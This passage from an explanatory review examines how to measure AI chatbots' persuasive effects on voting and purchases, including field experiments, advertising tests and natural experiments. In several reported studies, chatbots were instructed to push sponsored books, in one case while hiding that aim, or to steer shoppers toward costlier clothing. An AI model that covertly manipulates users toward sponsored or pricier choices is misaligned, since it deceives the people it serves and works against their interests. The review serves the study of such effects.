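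Kalla and Broockman found two rare cases in which campaigns persuaded voters. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding people who were open to persuasion. In the second, the campaign contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect later decayed. Most chatbot experiments resemble the second case, because they measure opinions right after a conversation that may take place months before anyone votes.

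Choosing the right voters to contact can greatly increase the number of votes a campaign gains. Working America, a canvassing organization, ran experiments early in a campaign to learn who could be persuaded. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman. A campaign that uses AI to text voters could run such a test cheaply, because software can assign people at random and record every conversation.

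These field experiments tested older campaign methods, so they do not prove that a chatbot would have no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed opinions more than professional canvassers did in typed conversations. But if canvassing changes almost no votes late in a general election, a method twice as persuasive could also change very few.

### When people recognize persuasion

People resist persuasion more when they know someone wants to change their minds. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested, described earlier, cut persuasion by about half. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable effect beyond that of a general warning that chatbots may present only one side. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, the warnings did not measurably lower general trust in AI, so people seem to have become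 more careful about the persuasive conversation in particular.

If a survey experiment with no warning finds an effect of 10 points, a campaign that has to announce its purpose might expect about 5. This estimate is uncertain because participants in the warning studies saw the warning immediately before the conversation, whereas people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

People's awareness that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can't explain every case in which effects shrink. In the eight-week experiment, participants noticed the open persuasion much more than the hidden arguments, yet the open persuasion had about ten times the effect. Knowing about the attempt may weaken an argument, but a long argument can still have a larger effect than a short one people overlook.

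Recognizing that a contact comes from an AI can also affect whether people agree to a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom, randomly varying whether it would come from a person or a chatbot and whether it would try to inform or persuade. Respondents in both countries judged the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form opinions. It also lowered their trust in the organization and made them more inclined to avoid future contact.

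The researchers also measured willingness to take part, but it is not among the five outcomes on which they report a penalty for AI. People who dislike campaign chatbots may therefore still answer one. Respondents were also judging a description, and someone who objects to political chatbots in principle may still reply when a text arrives about a local school.

Campaigns that use a chatbot could lose support among people who never talk to it. In the Scottish survey by Luxton and colleagues, 53 percent of people aged 16 to 24 said they would be less likely to vote for a party or candidate that had used AI in its campaign. Most of them will probably not change their vote over it, but an experiment that measures only the chatbot's effect on its users would miss any who do.

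### How much shrinkage is normal?

Research on nudges offers a useful comparison. A nudge is a small change in how an organization presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. Nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered 23 million people.

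DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the five-sixths difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to effects disappearing in the real world. Suppose 20 teams test a letter that raises responses by 1 point, and each study is so small that only an estimate of 6 points or more would be statistically significant. If journals print only the significant results, readers will believe the letter has an effect of at least 6 points. A government that tests it on a million people will find an effect of about 1 point, even though the letter works as well as before.

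Selective publication should be a smaller problem for the largest AI experiments. With nearly 77,000 participants, the 707-issue study could measure its main effects precisely, and it would probably have been published even if those effects had been half as large. Small studies of a new chatbot technique are more likely to be published only when the technique seems to work.

The order of effects may carry over from the laboratory to the field better than their size. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) reviewed experiments run in both settings and found a rank correlation of 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in the laboratory usually had larger effects in the field. But rank correlation ignores size. Three messages with effects of 10, 20 and 30 points in the laboratory and 1, 2 and 3 points in the field would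 have a perfect correlation of 1.

A survey may therefore be good enough for a campaign choosing between two messages, even if it greatly overstates both effects. This works best when the same outcome is measured in the survey and in the field. In the petition experiments described earlier, the chatbots that changed attitudes most did not reliably collect the most signatures.

### Carrying a result to another population

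Researchers can correct for some differences between a panel and the public. The basic method is to estimate the effect separately in each relevant group, then average those effects according to each group's share of the public:

**effect in the public = sum of (effect in each group × that group's share of the public)**

Suppose a persuasive conversation moves people who are willing to chat about politics by 10 scale points and everyone else by 2. In a paid panel, 80 percent are willing, so the average effect is 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2, or 8.4 points. Among the public, only 10 percent are willing, so the average effect is 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 2, or 2.8 points. The average falls by two-thirds even though the effect within each group is the same.

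Researchers can get the same answer by weighting individual participants. Unwilling people make up 20 percent of the panel but 90 percent of the public, so each counts as 4.5 people. Each willing person counts as one-eighth of a person. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mainly on a small group. By a standard approximation, a panel of 1,000 people weighted this way gives about as much information as 246 people drawn from the public.

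The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Unwilling people in the panel respond like unwilling people outside it. This may be false, because even the unwilling panelists agreed to join a research study.
- The panel contains some people from every group that matters. If nobody over 80 took part, no weight can reveal how people over 80 would respond.
- Researchers know each group's share of the public and can identify the same groups in the panel. Age and party are easy to record, but willingness to discuss politics with a chatbot is much harder to measure.
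- The conversation, the outcome and the timing stay the same, and people do not influence each other.

Even when all of these hold, 2.8 points is the effect of giving everyone the conversation, including the 90 percent who would not choose it. If only the willing 10 percent talk with the chatbot, the shift across the whole public is 0.10 × 10, or 1 point. The 1-point estimate applies to a chatbot people can ignore, while the 2.8-point estimate could apply to one they have to use, for example to get a government service.

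The correction can also go the other way. Velez and colleagues suspect that willing people are the most politically engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. If the effects are 2 points for willing people and 10 for everyone else, the panel average is 3.6 points and the effect of reaching everyone is 9.2. But if only willing people use the chatbot, the shift across the population is 0.2 points, because the people it would persuade most never use it. Researchers could find out which pattern is correct by asking participants whether they would choose the conversation, then assigning it at random regardless of the answer.

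Egami and Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity* (2023), separate four ways a new situation can differ from an experiment: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context. Weighting mainly corrects for differences in the people. It cannot correct for the difference between a ten-minute argument and a passing remark, an opinion and a vote, or a quiet week and the last days of a campaign. For AI persuasion, those differences may be larger than differences in the people, so even a sample that matches the electorate perfectly could produce a wrong estimate.

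When researchers can't estimate the size of an effect in a new situation, Egami and Hartman suggest asking whether it would at least have the same direction. They propose deliberately varying the treatments, outcomes and settings to test whether the direction holds. Chatbots have moved opinions toward the side they argued for across different models, issues and countries, which makes a reversal less likely in similar settings. But a campaign with a large budget also needs to know the size of the effect, because 5 points would be worth far more to it than 0.1 points.

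### Could surveys understate the effect?

Most survey experiments measure the effect of one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Outside surveys, a person may use the same assistant every day for years. Repetition, trust and the assistant's knowledge of the person could each make its influence larger than the effect measured in a survey.

Small effects can add up if a new one arrives before the last has faded. In the 707-issue study, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the same proportion fades each week, about 81 percent remains after one week. If a user has one conversation a week and each adds 1 point, the total eventually levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or a little over 5 points. An experiment with a single conversation would measure only the 1 point from that conversation.

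This calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation persuades as much as the first. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and commentators have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and accumulate over several. Repeated arguments could also lose force as they become familiar. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear accumulation, but most participants received too few arguments to test for it well.

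The evidence on trust is mixed. Luettgau and colleagues found that among British voters who had used chatbots for political information in 2024, 87 percent considered them more accurate than inaccurate and 62 percent considered them politically neutral. In Scotland, Luxton and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of respondents thought AI was more reliable and less biased than other sources, but only 13 percent rated its political information very or completely accurate. Younger people, who used AI most, were the most likely to call it biased. In the eight-week experiment, the effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

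Personalization added less than 1 point in the 707-issue study. Those chatbots had a few facts that participants had just supplied, whereas an assistant with years of conversations might have details about a user caring for a sick parent and worrying about the rent, and could connect a policy to both. We don't yet know whether that would persuade people much more, because a short survey can't recreate years of conversations.

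Some users also ask for advice, which few persuasion experiments allow. A person who has no idea which judge to vote for and asks a chatbot to choose may accept its answer without a long argument, since they have no prior choice to defend. Such requests made up only about 0.01 percent of US Claude conversations in late September, but survey experiments that assign people an opponent are poor evidence of how often those users would follow the advice.

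## How can AI's effect on purchases be measured?

AI's effect on buying is much easier to study than its effect on voting. An online shop records what each customer bought, when, and at what price, while election records show whether someone voted but not for whom. The shop can also randomly choose which customers get a chatbot, and it can repeat the test next month instead of waiting for the next election.

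AI's effect on purchases is still hard to measure. Most people who visit a shop or see an advertisement buy nothing, and the few who buy spend widely different amounts, so a few large orders can make an ineffective chatbot look profitable. A recorded sale may also replace a similar purchase the customer would have made anyway.

### Choosing a book and keeping it

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of nearly 5,500. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote as sponsored products, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead.

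| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book over $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 38.2% |

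Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no clear difference to which books people chose. Telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely linked to success were describing the other books flatly and adding warnings about them. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this link may not be causal. The labels did not reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount, but the labeled version was tested in a second study about two weeks after the first.

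The persuading chatbot's effect on keeping the book is much less certain. People who used it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to keep their book than people who used the search engine (confidence interval −4.7 to 13.8). Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot must have created real interest, because people who had merely given in to it would have taken the dollar more often. That is plausible, but more than 60 percent of participants in every group took the dollar, even though the books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. Most people therefore cared little about the book they had chosen.

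Together, the two outcomes help separate switching from extra sales. Suppose that, within each group, people who picked a sponsored book were as likely to keep it as people who picked another book. Of every 100 people using the search engine, about 7 would keep a sponsored book and 26 would keep another. With the persuading chatbot, about 23 would keep a sponsored book and 15 another. Sales of sponsored books would roughly triple, but most of the added sales would replace sales of other books, and the total would rise only from 33 to 38. The experiment can't rule out that the true change in the total was zero.

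A publisher paying for promotion would care about the 16 extra sales of its own books, while a shop that earns the same on every book would care about the 5 extra sales overall. Neither figure shows what would happen if people had to pay full price, because participants chose between a free book and a dollar. They also had to choose a book, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot makes people buy when they only meant to browse.

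A chatbot can also raise the amount people spend on a purchase they were going to make anyway. In a laboratory experiment, Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. A version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items raised spending by more than €1 on average compared with ordinary online search. The items they bought with its help did not have better customer ratings.

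### AI assistants in working shops

The largest set of published retail experiments comes from an online marketplace that sells to customers in more than 100 countries. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analyzed randomized tests that the company ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Two of the researchers were consultants for the company at the time, and a third was an employee.

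The table shows changes compared with the company's usual practice. Conversion is the share of people who buy something or, for the advertisement titles, the share of products that sell.

| Use of AI | Size of the test | Clicks | Conversion | Sales revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering questions before a purchase | 44,614 people | not reported | +21.7% | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating searches | 1.8 million people | +2.0% per product viewed | +1.2% | +2.9% |
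| Product descriptions | 4.8 million people | not reported | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | 13.7 million people | +3.1% | +3.0% | +1.6% (unclear) |
| Titles of Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | fewer | −2.3% (unclear) | −4.5% (unclear) |

"Unclear" means the result could easily be due to chance. Almost all the gains came from more people buying. The average amount each buyer spent did not change detectably in any of the tests.

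The chatbot's 16.3 percent effect is large partly because people in the control group who asked a question got an automatic reply that no one was available to help. This was the company's normal practice, so the figure applies to a shop that leaves such questions unanswered, but the reply itself may have put some customers off. In another test, Fang and colleagues compared human agents with a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person. Customers who got the chatbot spent 11.5 percent more, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

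These results also don't show how much of the gain came from persuasion. A customer who asks whether a charger fits a Polish socket and gets a correct answer may buy it without anyone arguing for it. The company did not share the conversations, so the researchers could not separate useful information from sales talk. They did find that customers were no more likely to return products they bought with AI's help, and that their ratings did not fall. This makes it less likely that the chatbot misled people into buying things they didn't want.

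*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a newer and larger trial, randomly divided 14.8 million visitors into groups on 100 websites, including those of furniture shops, hotels and language schools, between May and September 2026. One group saw no chatbot, another could use Javo, a sales assistant trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and a third could use an otherwise identical assistant that ran on GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, a fourth group could chat with the site's own sales staff.

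Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with no chatbot (confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9) and conversion by 8.0 percent. These are intent-to-treat effects, averaged over all visitors offered Javo, and only 8 percent of those visitors wrote to it. If all the extra revenue came from that 8 percent, Javo would have raised their spending by an average of 124 percent of what the average visitor spends. Tannenbaum notes that this is not a causal estimate for the people who chatted. They may already have been big spenders, and seeing the chat window may have affected visitors who never used it.

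There are good reasons to treat this trial cautiously. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody registered the analysis plan publicly before the trial. According to the paper's methods, Javo would count as no worse than human staff if its conversion rate was at most 10 percent lower, but the results use a limit of 7 percent. Javo brought in 16.9 percent more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 assistant but only 10.0 percent more than no chatbot, which would mean that the GPT-5.2 assistant reduced revenue by about 6 percent. That could be true, but it would be surprising, given that the marketplace's much older chatbot increased sales.

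Both assistants in the trial told visitors they were AI, and this disclosure can greatly affect sales. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot was as effective as proficient employees at persuading customers to renew loans. Telling customers beforehand that they were talking to a machine cut purchases by about 80 percent. Customers may have become more used to buying from chatbots since then, but a trial of an undisclosed chatbot still may not predict the sales of one that has to identify itself.

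### Why millions of customers may not be enough

The test of marketing messages included 13.7 million people but did not show whether AI raised sales revenue. Only about 0.16 percent of them bought anything on the day that Fang and colleagues analyzed. AI-written messages added 48 buyers per million people. Revenue was much noisier than the number of buyers, because one person might spend $5 and another $500. A standard calculation from the published figures gives a confidence interval of about −5 to +8 percent for the effect on revenue, which is consistent with either a serious loss or a very profitable improvement.

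Part of the problem was that only 40 percent of the treatment group received AI-written messages. But the main problem, common to nearly all advertising, is that even large experiments measure returns imprecisely. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 large field experiments with American retailers and financial brokers. Most of the campaigns reached millions of people, but the typical confidence interval for the return on the money spent was more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to earn a 25 percent return might have lost 25 percent or earned 75 percent.

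Lewis and Rao explain this with a typical campaign. Customers spend an average of $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, and the advertising costs 14 cents per person. If it raises sales by 5 percent, each person spends 35 cents more on average. At a profit margin of 50 percent, that is 17.5 cents of profit for 14 cents of advertising, a return of 25 percent. But a single customer who happens to spend $500 adds as much revenue as the advertising adds across more than 1,400 people. An experiment large enough to average out such chance purchases can easily need to observe ten million people for a week.

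How much spending varies between customers depends on whom researchers include. The standard deviation of spending was about 5 times the average among people who had asked the marketplace a question before buying, and more than 50 times the average among people who were only sent a message. Because of this difference, and because the chatbot's effect was ten times as large as the messages' effect in percentage terms, a test with 44,614 customers could detect the chatbot's effect, while one with 13.7 million could not detect the effect of the messages.

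### Clicks on AI-written advertisements

Companies often measure clicks instead of sales because clicks are far more common. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used clicks for this reason. The researchers work at Meta, which offers advertisers a tool that rewrites the text of advertisements. They trained a new model for the tool on data about which past advertisements people had clicked. For ten weeks in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either the new model or an older one that imitated examples of good advertisements.

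The new model raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent. Both groups had AI help, so this is the gain from a better model, not from using AI instead of a human writer. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5 percent more versions of their advertisements, so some of the improvement may have come from giving Facebook more versions to choose from. Jiang and colleagues did not use purchases as an outcome because there were too few. More clicks don't necessarily mean more sales. The marketplace's phone messages, for example, raised clicks by 3.1 percent with no clear effect on revenue.

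Comparisons of AI with human designers have given mixed results. The business school NYU Stern describes experiments in which advertisements made entirely by AI had click rates up to 19 percent higher than those made by human experts. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) also reports higher click rates for AI-made images. On the advertising network Taboola, people clicked on 0.76 percent of AI-made advertisements and 0.65 percent of human-made ones, according to AdNews' *Study: AI ads match human creative* (2026). This 17 percent lead disappeared under the strictest statistical controls, which compared pairs of advertisements from the same campaign and period, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. AI-made advertisements were probably more common in campaigns that would have attracted more clicks anyway.

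### When the platform chooses the audience

An A/B test, in which a platform shows one advertisement to one group and a second advertisement to another, doesn't avoid this problem on platforms such as Facebook. Their software looks for the people in each group who are most likely to respond to that group's advertisement, instead of showing it to a random sample.

Suppose bargain hunters click on 4 percent of the advertisements they see and everyone else clicks on 1 percent, regardless of who wrote them. The platform's software targets the AI-written advertisement at bargain hunters, so they make up 80 percent of its audience but only 40 percent of the audience for the human-written one. The AI-written advertisement gets a click rate of 0.80 × 4 + 0.20 × 1, or 3.4 percent. The human-written one gets 0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 1, or 2.2 percent. The test seems to show that AI writes much better advertisements,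 even though the two texts are equally persuasive.

Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025). The test result can still be useful to an advertiser who plans to stay on the same platform, because the platform will keep choosing audiences the same way. But the test can't show which text is more persuasive to a given reader, and its result may not hold on another platform.

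Researchers who test advertisements on real platforms have to work around this. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) used the social network X to run advertisements made by human teams and by people working with AI. They split-tested five advertisements in each campaign, so that the audiences did not overlap, and adjusted for the money the platform's automatic bidding had spent on each. The platform could still choose whom to reach within each share of the audience. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which also tested advertisements on X, therefore describes its estimates as effects "conditional on the platform's optimization algorithm."

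Researchers can avoid comparing two audiences that the platform has chosen by counting purchases among everyone randomly assigned to an advertisement, including people who never saw it. But the result combines the effect of the text with the effect of the platform's targeting, and this method brings back the noise that makes sales hard to study.

### What referrals from ChatGPT can't prove

Many shops compare how often customers from different sources buy, instead of running experiments. Since August 2024, ChatGPT has given users links to shops, so these comparisons include visitors from ChatGPT too.

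*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (*Marketing Science*, 2026) analyzed a year of data from 973 shopping sites with combined revenue of about $20 billion. The sites recorded just over 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT and about 164 million by other visitors. After adjusting for the site, device and month, the researchers found that visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from paid social media advertisements, but less likely than visitors from any other source. The difference between visitors from ChatGPT and those from unpaid search results was small and disappeared in several alternative analyses.

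Smaller industry studies disagree even about whether visitors from AI chatbots are more likely to buy than others. The *Marketing Science* article cites one in which 15.9 percent of visits from AI chatbots led to a purchase, compared with 1.8 percent of visits from search engines. Another found that visitors from AI were 9 percent less likely to buy than other visitors.

None of these figures measures ChatGPT's effect on sales. The *Marketing Science* researchers acknowledge this by calling their study descriptive. ChatGPT showed the links when users expressed an intention to buy. Suppose Lena has decided to replace her broken espresso machine, asks ChatGPT which one to get, clicks on a link and buys the machine. If she would otherwise have found the same shop through a search engine, ChatGPT added nothing to the shop's sales, even though the shop records the purchase as coming from ChatGPT.

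The records can also miss sales that ChatGPT caused, because they credit a purchase to whatever brought the customer to the site on that visit. If ChatGPT convinces Lena to buy the machine and she types in the shop's address the next day, the shop counts her as a direct visitor. The referral data could therefore overstate or understate the true effect. The effect may also change over time, because visitors from ChatGPT became more likely to buy during the year, while the average order value fell.

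The same problem arises when a company studies its own sales chats. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) used an AI model to score conversations and compared the scores with records of completed payments. Customers who already intend to buy may be friendlier and ask better questions, which would make the seller's messages look better too. Randomly assigning sales strategies would show whether a good conversation leads to more purchases.

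### Can statistical adjustment replace an experiment?

A company with enough data about its customers might hope to measure an advertisement's effect by comparing people who saw it with otherwise similar people who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tested this in *Close Enough?*, using 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook. They set aside the randomized control groups and tried to reproduce the experiments' results by comparing people who had seen the advertisements with people who had not, using more than 5,000 facts about each user.

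The table gives the median increase in each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps such as buying, the better method estimated an increase nearly five times as large as the experiments did. Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond, and even thousands of recorded traits did not fully capture how those people differed from others. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments by Gordon and other colleagues, also found that such methods often failed to match the experimental results.

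In Lewis and Rao's example, a small hidden difference between shoppers makes a worthless advertising campaign appear to earn a 25 percent return. The people who see the advertisement would have spent 35 cents more than other people anyway, and the company fails to adjust for this. A comparison of ChatGPT users with other shoppers could easily have a larger error, because shops know much less about their visitors than Facebook knows about its users.

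### Holdouts and ghost ads

The standard method is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of customers from whom a company withholds an advertisement or chatbot. Comparing the purchases of everyone assigned to the holdout with those of everyone else gives an unbiased estimate of the effect, but the estimate can be very imprecise when few people would have seen the advertisement anyway.

Suppose a shop randomly divides 200,000 customers into two equal groups and advertises to one of them. Only a tenth of the customers visit a website where the advertisement appears. Two percent of customers would buy something without the advertisement, and seeing it raises that to 2.5 percent. The shop gets 2,050 purchases from the group it advertised to and 2,000 from the other. Chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 60 purchases, so the shop can't tell whether the advertisement worked.

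The shop could remove most of this noise by leaving out the people who never saw the advertisement. It knows who saw it in the first group, but it also needs to know who in the holdout would have seen it. It could show the holdout a charity's advertisement in the same places, but it has to pay for that space, and a platform that targets each advertisement separately will show the charity's to different people.

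Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer describe a better method in *Ghost Ads* (2017). The platform chooses advertisements as usual for everyone. Whenever it is about to show the shop's advertisement to someone in the holdout, it records a "ghost ad" and shows the next advertisement in line instead. In the example, the shop can now compare the 10,000 people who saw its advertisement with the 10,000 in the holdout who would have seen it. The first group makes 250 purchases and the second makes 200. That difference of 50 is more than twice the 21 or so that chance would typically produce.

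The method also gives the right counterfactual, because people in the holdout see whatever would have appeared if the shop had not advertised, which may be a competitor's offer. Johnson and colleagues tested a version of the method on advertisements that a retailer showed to people who had already visited its site. The advertisements increased visits by 17.2 percent and purchases by 10.5 percent.

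The same idea can work for chatbots. The marketplace's chatbot test included only people who had asked for help, so the researchers knew who would have used the chatbot in both groups. In the Javo trial, both AI assistants had the same chat window and greeting, so visitors decided whether to write before they saw any difference between the two. Tannenbaum could therefore compare the people who chatted with each assistant, and found that Javo's conversion rate was 21.6 percent higher. This works less well for the comparison with human staff, because visitors saw a different greeting and may have been more or less willing to write to a person.

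An AI company could use ghost recommendations to measure the effect of a general chatbot. Whenever the chatbot was about to recommend a shop, software would randomly withhold the link from some users and record that it had done so. Comparing the two groups' purchases in the shop's sales records would show how many purchases the links added. Outsiders can't run this test, because only the company knows when a link would have appeared.

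Even a perfect holdout at one shop can't show whether people bought more overall, because the shop doesn't see what they stop buying elsewhere. Sales can also affect one another within the experiment. If Javo helps one visitor book the last room in a hotel, a visitor in the holdout can't book it, and the comparison overstates the gain. For this reason, Tannenbaum planned a separate analysis that excluded dates when hotels had sold out.

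Short tests may also count purchases that would have happened later anyway. The marketplace's search tests lasted nine days each, so a lamp that a customer bought during the test instead of a week later would count as an extra sale. Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the company's uses of AI together add about $5 in sales per consumer each year. That estimate assumes that the short-term gains last all year and that the four uses don't take sales from one another. Keeping the same customers in a holdout for a full year would test both assumptions.

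## Can natural experiments reveal AI's effect on a whole population?

Outsiders can't make an AI company withhold its chatbot from a random half of its users, but something similar can happen when a regulator bans a chatbot in one country, a server fails, or an employee changes the chatbot's instructions overnight. If the people affected are otherwise like everyone else, researchers can compare the two groups almost as if they had run an experiment. Economists have used this method to estimate how television news changed votes across thousands of American towns.

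### Two ways to use an unplanned change

Suppose a phone company starts offering a chatbot in the town of Ashby but not in nearby Milton, and the chatbot favors a ballot measure. Over the next year, support for the measure rises from 40 to 46 percent in Ashby and from 45 to 49 percent in Milton. Support is still lower in Ashby, but that was true before the chatbot arrived. The 6-point rise in Ashby isn't the chatbot's effect either, because support also rose in a town without it. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

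**effect = change among the exposed − change among the unexposed**

Here the effect is 6 − 4, or 2 percentage points. The towns can start at different levels of support, but the method assumes that support in Ashby would also have risen by 4 points without the chatbot. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If students who liked the measure were moving to Ashby that year, support might have risen by 6 points anyway, and the true effect would be zero. Researchers can check whether support in the two towns changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more plausible, but still not proven.

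The other common design, instrumental variables, uses something that makes some people more likely to be exposed. In a hypothetical example, a phone maker has two factories, and only one installs a chatbot on its phones. Shops sell both kinds without distinguishing them. Among people whose phone came with the chatbot, 30 percent use it and 51 percent support the measure. Among the others, 10 percent use it and 50 percent support the measure.

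**effect on people nudged into exposure = difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure**

The result is 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 percentage points. This is the same division that gave the complier effect earlier, but here nobody assigned the phones at random. The estimate is therefore valid only if the factory that made a phone is unrelated to the owner's politics and affects the owner's opinion only through the chatbot. If the first factory also installed a news app that raised support by half a point, the estimate would be 2.5 points too high, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies the error by five.

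### Fox News reaches some towns first

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. Cable systems could carry a limited number of channels, and each company made its own agreement with Fox, so some towns got the channel years before their neighbors. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered Fox News in 32.5 percent of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 percent. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used these differences to study presidential voting in 9,256 towns, a fifth of which had the channel by 2000.

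Simply comparing towns that got Fox News with towns that did not is misleading, because the channel had mostly entered larger, more urban towns with bigger cable systems, where voting may have been changing for other reasons. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 5.9 percentage points in towns that got Fox News and by 7.1 points in towns that did not, which would suggest that the channel reduced the Republican vote. The table shows how the estimate changed as DellaVigna and Kaplan made the towns more comparable. All of these estimates give more weight to towns with more voters.

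| Comparison | Estimated effect of Fox News on the Republican share |
|---|---|
| All towns, no adjustment | −0.25 points (unclear) |
| Adjusted for the towns' populations, such as age, education and income | +0.27 points (unclear) |
| Also adjusted for the size of the cable system | +0.80 points |
| Also limited to towns in the same congressional district | +0.42 points |
| Limited to towns in the same county instead | +0.69 points |

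"Unclear" means that the result could easily be due to chance. The last two estimates are the most credible because they compare nearby towns. Once the researchers adjusted for the cable system, towns in the same district with and without Fox News had similar populations and had voted similarly in 1996.

Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one, partly address the concern that the researchers could have made adjustments until they found an effect. Towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not moved detectably toward the Republicans between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003 had not moved toward the Republicans before it arrived.

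But the estimate depends on some choices. An earlier draft of the study found no effect. It counted small towns as heavily as large ones, included towns with doubtful data and left out four states. DellaVigna and Kaplan give sensible reasons for changing each of these, but the different result shows how fragile small effects can be. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) also found that almost 40 percent of the places the study counted as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it. More accurate data lowered the estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random labeling mistakes usually make an effect look smaller, so the drop suggests that these mistakes were not random.

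The original estimates imply that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide. Turnout also rose, especially in Democratic districts, so some of the gain probably came from people who would not otherwise have voted. Republican candidates for the Senate gained about 0.7 points, even though Fox News barely covered most of their races. Viewers therefore seem to have become more Republican in general, not just more supportive of George W. Bush.

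To calculate a persuasion rate, DellaVigna and Kaplan also needed to know who watched. In the within-district comparison, having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who watched it at least half an hour a week by 3.7 percentage points. Dividing the 0.42-point shift in votes by 3.7 gives about 11 percent, and a small correction for turnout brings this to the 11.6 percent given earlier. The within-county comparison gives 28 percent. If the audience includes everyone who remembered watching in the past week, the rates fall to 3 and 8 percent. Official results record votes precisely, so much of this range comes from uncertainty about exposure.

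### Channel 25 or channel 65

Within a few years, nearly every cable system carried Fox News, leaving few towns without it for comparison. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number as an instrument. Popular channels tend to have low numbers, so someone flicking from one of them is more likely to stop at Fox News if it is on channel 25 than if it is on channel 65.

Martin and Yurukoglu found that each place further down the channel list cut viewing of Fox News by 0.174 minutes per household a week and the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by 0.027 percentage points. Dividing the change in vote share by the change in viewing gives about 0.155 points for each weekly minute. When they also adjusted for how much local satellite subscribers watched the channel, the estimate was 0.12 points a minute. A typical difference in channel position changed weekly viewing by about 2.5 minutes,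 which corresponds to 0.3 points of the vote.

The channel number is a useful instrument only if cable companies did not choose it to suit local politics. Companies often gave a new channel the next free number, which depended on when they upgraded their equipment and finished negotiating. Fox News did not get better channel numbers in places that had voted Republican or donated to Republicans in 1996.

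Satellite subscribers provide a further test, because they get the same channel numbers wherever they live. If cable companies had given Fox News low numbers in areas where people liked it, satellite subscribers in those areas would have watched it more too. Martin and Yurukoglu found no such pattern, so hidden differences in taste are unlikely to explain the result.

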